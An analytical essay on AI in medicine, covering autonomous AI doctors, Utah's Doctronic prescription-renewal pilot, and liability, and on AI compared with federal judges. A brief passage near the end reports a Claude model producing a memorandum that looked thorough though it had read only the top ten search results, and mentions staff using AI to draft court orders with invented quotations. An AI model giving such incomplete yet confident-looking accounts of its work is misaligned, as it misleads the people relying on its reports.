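The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that AI should assist doctors. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reports that the AMA released a framework with the Digital Medicine Society in the same week as the essay, insisting that doctors remain central to care. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. He also questioned whether performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine.

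Neither argument answers the essay's main claim. Many people might prefer a human doctor today but change their minds if the AI's patients survived more often. However one defines the practice of medicine, patients still want the right diagnosis. Whyte's criticism of the evidence is stronger. According to TecnoAndroid, he objects that many of the studies were unblinded simulations and that some did not support the essay's conclusion. Emanuel replies that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his forecast concerns the next four years. This is a reasonable defence of a forecast, but it doesn't justify removing doctors from a hospital now.

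Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees with more of the essay. In his recent book *A Giant Leap*, he argued that doctors aided by AI would provide the best care and that AI alone would be medicine's "economy class". But in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) accepts that AI will often outperform people when it has well-chosen facts, and that doctors who intervene may get in the way. He also expects AI to learn to pick out the important facts from a messy real case.

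Wachter disagrees because doctors do more than diagnose and prescribe. He compares them to doormen, whom expensive apartment buildings still employ despite automatic doors because they also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. Similarly, doctors break bad news and help patients make difficult choices. A hospital that defined the job as diagnosis and prescribing might get rid of its doctors before it realised what else they did.

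Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping doormen does not kill anyone. They note that doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year, and that between 15% and 35% of older people living outside institutions receive drugs that are inappropriate for them under guidelines. They also compare supervised AI to cars with automatic safety features, which they say kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

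These figures show that ordinary medical care could be much better, but not how many of the mistakes an AI would avoid or how many new ones it would make. The car comparison is imperfect because a driver with automatic braking still does most of the driving, while a supervising doctor might only review decisions the AI has made.

Wachter's comparison also has a gap, because breaking bad news doesn't require the power to change a prescription. Prasad observes that a nurse or a palliative care doctor could provide much of the comfort that patients want from an oncologist. A clinic could therefore keep people for conversation and care while the AI made certain decisions alone. That would meet only part of Wachter's objection, since helping a patient choose a treatment is hard to separate from deciding what the treatment should be.

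Both sides want better evidence. The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the case for AI remains unproven without studies of real-world medicine, and Emanuel also wants such studies. Khosla, in *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, calls for experiments that put AI in control. A trial could randomly assign suitable patients to AI alone, a doctor alone, or a doctor who reviews the AI's decisions, and then compare the groups' health. As in Kenya, it would need a great many patients to detect a modest benefit.

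### Must a doctor follow a more accurate AI?

As long as doctors remain in charge, they will sometimes disagree with a system that has a better record than they do. Pozzi and colleagues explore this with an imaginary case. A 75-year-old arrives at hospital short of breath, and a scan finds a small blood clot in the lung. Blood thinners could stop the clot from growing, but the patient has bled from the gut before and fears another bleed. Medical guidelines do not settle what to do. An AI recommends a full dose, while Dr Parker, an experienced doctor, would rather give no drug and watch the patient closely.

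Some philosophers argue that if the AI is more likely to be right than Dr Parker, she should, as a rational doctor, adopt its verdict as her own, at least when she has no special reason to doubt it. Pozzi and colleagues object that the doctor and the AI rely on different information. The AI compares the patient with many others, while Dr Parker has heard about this patient's fears. They also argue that claims about AI's accuracy are often inflated and that a good record in diagnosis does not make a system an authority on treatment.

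Pozzi and colleagues' example is a little unfair to the AI. They first describe it as able to adjust its advice for patients at high risk of bleeding, but later have it compare this patient with people who are "overall healthy". A system that ignored the bleeding history would be wrong. Their point about treatment is stronger, because there may be no single right answer. Patients differ in how much risk of bleeding they would accept to reduce the risk from the clot. The formula for review treats each answer as right or wrong, so it applies much better to identifying the clot than to deciding whether to treat it.

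A rule that doctors should overrule the AI also has problems. The EU's AI Act and guidance from the World Health Organization require that people be able to override a system, but Pozzi and colleagues note that such rules give doctors little help in deciding when to do it. A doctor with a strong aversion to algorithms could override the system constantly.

The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel suggest that a doctor who disagrees with an AI's diagnosis should get a second opinion from another doctor. This could help the reviewer who fixed 30 errors but spoiled 45 right answers among 1,000 patients. If an override took effect only when a second, equally skilled doctor independently reached the same conclusion, the pair would fix about 9 errors (100 × 0.3 × 0.3) and spoil about 2 right answers (900 × 0.05 × 0.05). Accuracy would rise from 90% to about 90.7% instead of falling to 88.5%.

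Real doctors often share training and blind spots, so the benefit would be smaller than this. Pozzi and colleagues add that a patient with a clot may not have time to wait, and that the second doctor might propose a third treatment. They would rather treat the disagreement as a reason to think again. Dr Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding. That could be sensible, but a compromise is not automatically safer than either original plan.

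A weaker duty seems easier to defend. If the AI estimates the risks of a clot and a bleed more accurately than Dr Parker can, she should have a good reason for giving the patient different estimates. She does not have to accept the AI's recommendation, because that also depends on how much the patient minds each risk.

A related question in negligence law is whether a doctor who ignores a better system is liable if the patient comes to harm. Some American legal scholars have predicted that malpractice law will eventually require doctors to use demonstrably superior machines. Berz argues that under English law, statistical superiority alone creates no duty to use an AI or follow it.

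English courts ask whether a doctor acted reasonably, not whether the decision turned out to be right. Under the *Bolam* test of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice. The *Bolitho* case of 1997 added that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a common practice can still be negligent if it is indefensible. Courts have already used this reasoning to question doctors who did not use available diagnostic technology. Refusing to use AI could therefore become negligent, but Berz thinks that would require more than a good average score from the AI.

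Berz thinks a regulator must have approved the system, and the hospital or another institution must have endorsed it. In her view, doctors must also know enough about how its makers tested it, and on whom, to judge whether it suits their patients. Once the system is in use, they need some way to interpret each result. She cites research in which models of a kind common in hospitals missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries, although such models can score well on standard measures.

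An average can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose an AI is right 94% of the time for most patients but only 70% of the time for a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Its overall accuracy is 91.6%, higher than that of a doctor who is right 88% of the time for both groups. A duty to follow whichever is more accurate overall would still make care much worse for the minority. Berz argues that a doctor who knows about such a weakness may have to tell patients in the affected group.

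Her article covers systems that find patterns in medical data and explicitly excludes generative AI, so it applies only by analogy to the LLMs in the *JAMA* essay. Doctors can ask an LLM for its reasons, but that may not solve the problem of interpretation. Pozzi and colleagues warn that explanations can give users a false sense of justification, and a fluent explanation may be especially persuasive when it is wrong.

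Berz also assumes that a doctor still makes the decisions and is legally accountable for them. The *JAMA* proposal would remove that doctor from some decisions, and an injured patient would then have to bring a claim against the clinic, the AI's maker or both. Physicians Practice notes that even for lightly supervised AI, nobody has settled how the practice, the physician and the vendor would share the blame.

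## Utah's prescription pilot and the licensing of medical AI

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot that could put a small part of the *JAMA* proposal into practice. In the pilot, Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health chatbot and an online clinic, uses AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Doctors still approve every renewal, but Utah plans to phase out this approval if the system proves safe. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI legally take part in renewal decisions.

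Renewals are a cautious place to start because somebody else has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. They still require some judgement, since a drug that suited a patient last year may now be unsafe because of a pregnancy, a kidney problem or a new prescription from another doctor.

### How the system handles a request

*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out each step. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. For example, a patient who has run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, opens an account, reads a notice that she is dealing with an AI, and proves her identity through an outside service. She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, checks that the name on the label is hers, and looks her up in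 Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If her doctor has since changed the dose, a clinician takes over.

Otherwise, the AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects or new symptoms. It also asks about her other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests she was due to have. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or refers her to a doctor. It isn't allowed to change the dose or prescribe anything new. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic doctor, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Doctronic initially charged $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

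The system can renew about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but this seems overstated. The memo also says that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and liver tests to statins, and the system can renew both.

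A larger gap, which the office acknowledges in its memo, is that Doctronic did not have to consult the patient's medical record. A record of past prescriptions does not include test results or hospital notes. The office accepts that this matters most for chronic illness, which is what the pilot covers. But it points out that ordinary renewals often involve little checking. Busy clinics approve them from a queue, and Utah pharmacists can already give some patients an emergency refill without asking a doctor.

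The office decided not to require access to records because that would exclude many patients who have no regular doctor. By one estimate, about 22% of Utah adults don't have one. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free online consultation, and ask those who refuse both why.

### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Doctronic's AI operates in Utah under an agreement with the state rather than a licence. A 2024 law created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can arrange for a regulator to set aside certain rules for one company for a limited time. The state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlawful conduct, which includes practising without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. Utah or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time.

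The agreement also protects the doctor named on each renewal. The division will not enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against doctors merely for being the named prescriber, if they have no direct contact with the patient. This seems to contradict the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describes the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians as "untouched".

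Doctors' review shrinks in three phases:

| Phase in the signed agreement | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

A doctor is involved in renewals only in phase one. After that, the AI would act autonomously, although a pharmacist could still stop a renewal. The office has since changed the rules so that a group of drugs moves to phase two only after 250 prescriptions within that group, instead of 250 in total, and only with the office's approval. The change is sensible because 250 renewals, mostly of vitamins and allergy pills, would show little about the safety of renewing blood thinners.

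### The first five months

Utah published its first results in May. According to the state's data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review each case agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. Doctors considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious. Overall, the AI and the first doctor agreed in about 85% of cases.

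Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives a figure of 97% for the recommended renewals, counting every renewal that either of two doctors considered appropriate. A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, but nobody rechecked the renewals the first had approved, so this method could only raise the figure. If the first doctors' doubts had been random, the second doctors would have approved about 91% of the doubtful cases too, bringing the total to about 99%. They approved only about two-thirds, which suggests that many of the doubts had some basis.

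The choice of figure could affect when doctors reduce their oversight. In other Utah pilots, where AI diagnoses conditions such as mild acne and recommends treatment, the AI and doctors must agree at least 95% of the time before doctors stop approving each prescription. If Utah applied that threshold to Doctronic's recommended renewals, the system would fail using the 91% figure and pass using the 97% figure.

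Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the AI's decisions, though the state has begun an independent check. The doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate using the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a new drug and the AI did not find it, the doctor could agree with the AI and both would be wrong. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for its Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but it does not rule out mistakes that the AI and the doctors share.

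The results are still more relevant than the evidence Doctronic had before the pilot. In the company's earlier study of 500 urgent-care consultations, its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, so that study was a weak guide to whether a patient should stay on a drug for another three months.

About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When its system disagreed with doctors, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

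The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. Even if both figures are right, they don't show how many deaths faster renewals would prevent. The 30% includes people who cannot afford their medicine, and faster renewals would not help them pay for it.

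### How much 250 clean cases can show

Even a perfect record in phase one would leave a lot of uncertainty about the rate of serious errors. If doctors reviewed 250 renewals and found no serious errors, they could rule out error rates above about 1.2% with the usual 95% confidence, but not lower rates. If the true error rate is p, the chance of 250 clean cases in a row is (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1.2%.

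Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for this. If (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and p is small, taking logarithms gives n × p ≈ 3, so after n cases without an error, the highest plausible error rate is about 3/n.

| Cases reviewed without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors at that rate in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
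| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be much lower. But the state would need about 30,000 clean cases to rule out a rate above one in 10,000. If doctors reviewed 5–10% of renewals, as in phase three, the AI would have to process 300,000 to 600,000 renewals before they had checked that many. To know whether the AI was safer than ordinary care, the state would also need to know how often ordinary renewals go seriously wrong.

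The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they caught only 30%, as in the earlier example of a doctor correcting an AI, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 4% after 250 apparently clean cases. The record also applies only to the version of the system that produced it. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found it overcautious. That might help patients, but the earlier clean cases would then be weaker evidence of safety, because the changed system would approve renewals that the old one had referred to a doctor.

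### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Board argued that every refill requires a new assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs. It warned that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

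Utah refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that doctors were checking every renewal. It also described the Board's role as advisory. The reply reasonably addressed fears about current patients, but it did not settle whether the AI could safely make the assessment alone in phase three.

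In May the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the call for suspension and argued that the AI office should defer to the Board on medical questions. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. Neither the Board nor the office is entirely neutral. Most of the Board's members are doctors, who may be reluctant to give up part of their work. The office's official objectives include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public.

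In response to the criticism, Utah removed two drugs from the pilot: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache drug containing butalbital. The office also proposed that the AI ask patients on blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each refill, and that these patients see a doctor after about 90 days. A working group of the Board now meets regularly with the office.

Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after the pilot began, so the reported results are for AI with a doctor in the loop. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and the state would have to make a new decision to extend it.

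### Licensing an AI

Temporary waivers are a poor long-term way to regulate medical AI, since each covers one company and eventually expires. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a licensing scheme in *JAMA* in May 2026, three months before Emanuel's essay on autonomous AI. Wachter and Emanuel worked together on the proposal although they disagree about whether AI should replace doctors. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has also called for licensing, with common standards for when an AI is ready to practise. The Insider, a Russian investigative news outlet, reports that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states are preparing bills to license medical AI.

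Utah's slides for the Board outline one possible scheme. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would evaluate the AI's training, and the state would then monitor the AI during a "digital residency", named after the supervised years that new doctors spend in hospitals. Afterwards, the state's licensing division would continue to enforce standards. Doctronic's three phases already resemble a short residency for a single task. The slides also list alternatives, such as keeping AI under a doctor's oversight or requiring evidence from clinical trials.

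A medical AI's licence should probably name the tasks it may do. A doctor's licence covers many tasks that no examiner has tested, on the assumption that somebody with broad training can handle them or will know when to ask for help. An AI's abilities are more uneven, so a good record in renewing prescriptions for blood pressure drugs would be weak evidence that it could choose a new drug.

The company can also replace the model overnight. The Stanford law professor Michelle Mello warned in *JAMA Health Forum* that once customers have accepted an AI system, its maker may be able to change it significantly without the same scrutiny. A licence could require new tests after a substantial change. It would also need to include a quick way to suspend the system, because a fault could affect all its patients at once, whereas a careless doctor harms only their own. But the company could also correct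 the fault for everyone on the same day.

Licensing fits a wider argument by the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who wants to move oversight from individual clinicians to regulators and institutions. Since reviewers can make an accurate AI's decisions worse, asking a doctor to approve each one may not be the best safeguard. A doctor who reviewed 20 renewals a day, or about 5,000 a year, would encounter an error that occurs once in 10,000 renewals only about once every two years, and might well miss it. A hospital group or regulator that pooled the work of 100 such doctors would have about 50 of those errors a year to learn from, if somebody detected them. It could also discover that the system was failing one group of patients, which no single doctor would see.

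But a regulator who reviews pooled results cannot prevent a mistake with the patient who needs a renewal today. The regulator also depends on information that often comes from the company. Utah's office requires monthly reports and has a legal duty to audit its pilots, but it has asked the Board for help evaluating about 40 new proposals. Moving oversight to institutions would work only if they had enough staff and independent data. Even then, a patient with an unusual problem would need a way to reach a doctor who could change the decision.

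### What the FDA requires

Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law allows a pharmacist to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to prescribe it. It also treats most software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, and makers generally need FDA clearance or approval before selling devices that carry more than a low risk. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, provided they can check the basis for its advice and do not have to rely mainly on it. An AI that renewed prescriptions by itself would have no such clinician, so the exemption would be hard to apply. Public Citizen cites several legal scholars who think such systems probably count as devices.

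The FDA has left the pilot alone, but its restraint gives companies no lasting permission. In January, Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, wrote that the agency had declined to comment and considered the matter outside its purview. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. According to The Insider, the agency has not authorised any AI chatbot. Lowell Schiller, the FDA's former chief counsel, told Politico that the agency might defer to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or might eventually require Doctronic to comply.

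### Who is liable when no doctor approved the decision

If the AI renewed a drug by itself and the patient was harmed, the patient could sue Doctronic. Utah's agreement protects the company from certain penalties by the state's licensing division, but leaves patients' legal rights intact. Doctronic must also carry malpractice insurance that covers its AI or be able to pay claims itself. This makes a patient who wins a claim more likely to be paid, but the patient would still have to prove that somebody was legally at fault.

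The doctor named on the prescription could face a claim too. Utah describes this doctor as accountable for the order, but in phase three they might never have seen the case. A court could therefore ask whether the doctor took reasonable care in setting up and supervising the system. The court might judge the company's AI by the standard of a competent doctor, or treat it as a product and ask whether it was defective. The agreement does not settle which test would apply, and Mello finds it unclear how far Doctronic would be accountable for injuries.

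Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that Doctronic's terms of service originally disclaimed liability for the system. They also capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, Utah's office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. It now reports that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

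An injured patient would also need evidence of what went wrong. Doctronic must log every decision point in the AI system, but the agreement exempts its AI from a state telehealth rule requiring providers to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. The patient might therefore have to go to court to find out what the AI asked and why it approved the drug.

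## AI and federal judges on the same legal cases

AI has begun to do parts of a judge's job. Researchers can compare AI with judges by giving an LLM and a judge the same case papers and asking each for a ruling. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago have done this twice, using cases that other researchers had already given to US federal judges. Both times, the AI followed the law more closely than the judges did. That doesn't necessarily make it the better judge, because lawyers have long disagreed about how closely judges should follow the law when it leads to a bad result.

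### A war-crimes appeal

The original experiment, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), used an appeal adapted from a real one at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each judge had 55 minutes to study the case and decide whether to uphold the lower court's decision.

The case came in four versions, and each judge saw only one. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either agreed with a precedent (an earlier ruling on the same point) or conflicted with it. Everything else stayed the same. If judges upheld the decision more often for one defendant than for the other, either his character had influenced them or the difference was due to chance. The same reasoning applies to the precedent.

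Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld the decision about 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to GPT-4o, the model that Penda used in Kenya. The precedent strongly affected its rulings but sympathy did not, the opposite of the pattern among the judges. Law students in the same experiment had decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, they report that it acknowledged the sympathetic facts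 and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

The evidence about the judges is less precise than the contrast suggests. Posner and Saran count 31 judges and the original study reports 32, so only about 16 considered each defendant's case. If 13 of 16 upheld the decision for one defendant and 6 of 16 for the other, the gap would be 44 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 to 74. An experiment this small would also probably miss a 30-point effect of precedent. Sympathy therefore probably influenced the judges, but the experiment does not show that they ignored precedent.

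The original researchers also described the precedent as weak, so a judge had some freedom to depart from it. A model that treats it as almost binding may be making a mistake of its own.

### A car accident under a rule and a standard

The second case, from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024), was about a car accident involving two states, Kansas and Nebraska. The accident happened in one state, but both parties lived in the other. Only one state capped the damages that an injured person could recover, and the judges had to decide which state's law applied.

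Which state's law applied depended on where the court sat. Half of the 61 judges were told that they sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. This is a rule, so a single fact, where the cars collided, settles the matter. The others were told that they sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. This is a standard, so the judge must weigh whatever bears on that relationship, such as where the accident happened, where the parties live and what they are arguing about. When two people from the same state argue about compensation, their home state usually has the stronger claim, since its residents will pay or receive the money.

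| Where the court sits | Accident in Kansas, both parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both parties from Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

The researchers also varied whether the injured person or the person being sued was more sympathetic, which made eight versions in all. Judges had 50 minutes.

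In *Silicon Formalism*, their second paper, Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-5. It reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did.

The judges were probably not guessing, even though 52% is about what a coin toss would score with two possible answers. The experiment was balanced so that several simple habits would each score 50%. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota one. A judge who always avoided the cap on damages would also be right half the time. Klerman and Spamann found signs of both habits. Their summary, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (posted by Lutzi, 2023), reports that judges who should have used the standard tended to decide as if the rule applied, and that judges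 tended to favour the injured person under both.

### Error or discretion

The judges may simply have gotten the law wrong, which is most plausible in Wyoming, where the rule left them little discretion. Klerman and Spamann (2021) noted in an early version of their paper that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap. If Wyoming's legislature or courts have chosen a rule, two people with identical accidents should not receive different amounts because they came before different judges.

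The judges may instead have used discretion that the scoring counted as error. Posner and Saran define an error as any departure from the law, but accept that a judge applying a standard may have been using the discretion it allows. A South Dakota judge who gave most weight to the place of the accident would have weighed a factor that the standard includes, but the result would still count as an error.

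Discretion explains the South Dakota results better than the Wyoming ones. But the judges followed the law only slightly more often under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard, and that difference could be due to chance. If freedom to weigh the facts were the main reason the judges departed from the law, the two states should have differed more. Sympathy for a particular party does not explain the departures either, since it had no detectable effect in this experiment. The lack of a detectable effect is also a reason for caution about the war-crimes result, which came from half as many judges.

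Judges who favor injured people in general may have carefully concluded that caps on damages are unfair, or they may be biased. A follow-up experiment could help distinguish these explanations by showing judges the argument for the other result and letting them reconsider. Judges who had overlooked the law would presumably change their ruling, while those who had used their discretion would keep it and explain why.

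Posner and Saran argue that human judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because they can depart from rules that would produce bad results. They also take GPT-4o's similarity to the students as a sign that it was the worse judge, since few people think students judge better than professionals. This second argument is weak. Students and judges differ in many ways, and the students may have been right about this case even though they would make poor judges overall. Posner and Saran concede that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old questions about what law is.

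Judges can also follow a bad rule and work to change it. Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge in Missouri, explains in Norton and Rapoport's *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025) that she must follow the law even when it forces her to create a bad precedent. In that case she will "hold my nose and do it". But she may rule from the bench instead of publishing an opinion, add a footnote urging the higher court to reconsider, or warn the lawyers beforehand that they would do better to settle. An experiment that records only the final ruling would score her the same as GPT-5.

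### Consistency and its limits

The models' rigidity extends beyond these two cases. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice, while people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do made them somewhat less rigid, so Posner and Saran's failure with such prompts may not apply to every model or case.

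Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. This could matter in sentencing, where a defendant can fairly complain if his sentence depends on which judge was on duty. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* gave two fictional cases of rape and violence to 123 retired judges and to versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, and the models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. But consistent sentences can all be too harsh, and nobody knows the correct sentence for either case, so the study used the judges' average as a benchmark.

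Models that are each consistent can still differ greatly from one another. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which models advised a party on whether to break a contract for a better offer when the other side could be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The models were giving advice, not rulings, but scholars disagree about this question much as judges disagree about hard cases. A court that chose one model would be choosing how such questions are answered in thousands of future cases.

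### From the file to the courtroom

The car-accident case tested a small part of judging, because its facts were agreed and the researchers could mark the answers as right or wrong. In a real trial, witnesses might disagree about whether the light was red or green, and the judge would have to decide whom to believe before applying the law. An LLM that reads a transcript cannot watch the witnesses, though people are worse at spotting liars than they tend to think.

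The case documents in an experiment are also more reliable than those in a lawsuit, where each side has a reason to mislead. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) describe giving an LLM questions from the oral argument in a case about TikTok. Many of its answers were impressive, but when a question included a false account of an earlier ruling, the model accepted it and reasoned from it. A lawyer on the other side would normally challenge such a claim, so an AI judge might do better with both sides present. However, the two experiments did not test the AI against deliberate deception.

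GPT-5 may also have been trained on Klerman and Spamann's study, which they published before its release, and this could have helped it. GPT-4o's training data could have included the real war-crimes judgment. The judges were at a disadvantage because they worked alone under time pressure, whereas Norton does her own research and discusses the issues with her law clerks. They also knew that nobody would lose money or go to prison because of their answer, which may have made them less careful than usual. For some purposes, a judge with clerks and a normal deadline would be a fairer comparison.

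Other tests suggest that AI's legal ability extends well beyond one car accident case. Ho and Martin cite a blinded study in which law professors compared answers to common questions about contracts and preferred the AI's to other professors' about 75% of the time. The professors rated 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with nearly 40% of one professor's answers. These are only written answers, and none of this evidence shows whether the people in a dispute would be treated more justly if an AI decided it.

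Posner discussed both experiments again in a lecture in April 2026. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that he still doubts AI will replace judges and expects them to rely on it without always admitting it. He gave three reasons for his doubt. First, AI cannot reliably explain its decisions, since the reasons it gives may not be what produced them. Second, judges work within a hierarchy of courts and respond to political and social pressure, which would be hard to reproduce. Third, AI learns from published opinions, which are official accounts that leave out much of how judges really decide.

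Research in his own field suggests a reply to the first reason. The judges in the war-crimes experiment did not mention the defendant's character in their written reasons either, though it seems to have influenced them. Written reasons are still useful because an appeal court can check whether they support the ruling, whatever the true motive was, and it can do the same with reasons written by an AI.

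The third reason may explain why GPT-4o was so formal. If judges write as though only precedent matters, a model trained on their opinions will learn to decide by precedent alone. Posner would still have people decide close cases, even if the result were arbitrary: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### How judges use AI now

Many judges already use AI, mostly for research. In a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges reported by Ho and Martin, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. About 20% formally banned AI in their chambers, another 18% discouraged it, and nearly a quarter had no official policy. One appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, asked an LLM whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He disclosed this in his opinion, and the answer did not affect the outcome.

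Two federal judges admitted that staff had used AI to draft orders containing invented material. One order attributed made-up quotations to the defendants and described motions to dismiss as denied when courts had granted them. Interim guidance for the federal courts, issued in July 2025 but never published, warns against delegating core judicial functions to AI. California lets each court ban generative AI from chambers altogether.

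A judge who checks every quotation could still miss what the AI left out. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 whether a federal agency had properly answered objections to a change in its environmental rules. In 18 minutes, the model searched a file of 88,800 public comments and wrote a memorandum with checkable citations. Ho and Martin noticed only by inspecting its search steps that it had read just the top ten results for each search. It could have missed an objection raised by only one group, and the memorandum would have looked equally thorough.

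The best evidence on AI in working courts comes from Pakistan, where trial judges have little research support and a large backlog. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. Training in JudgeGPT made judges use it about four times as much. It also shifted their use towards tasks such as improving a text and away from open legal questions, where wrong answers take longer to catch.

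Districts with more of the specifically trained judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, which suggests that the judges had not simply become hastier. But people who cannot afford to appeal may let a bad ruling stand, and the researchers partly used an LLM to assess the quality of the judges' writing. The trial is therefore good evidence that courts became faster, but weaker evidence that their decisions were as good as before.

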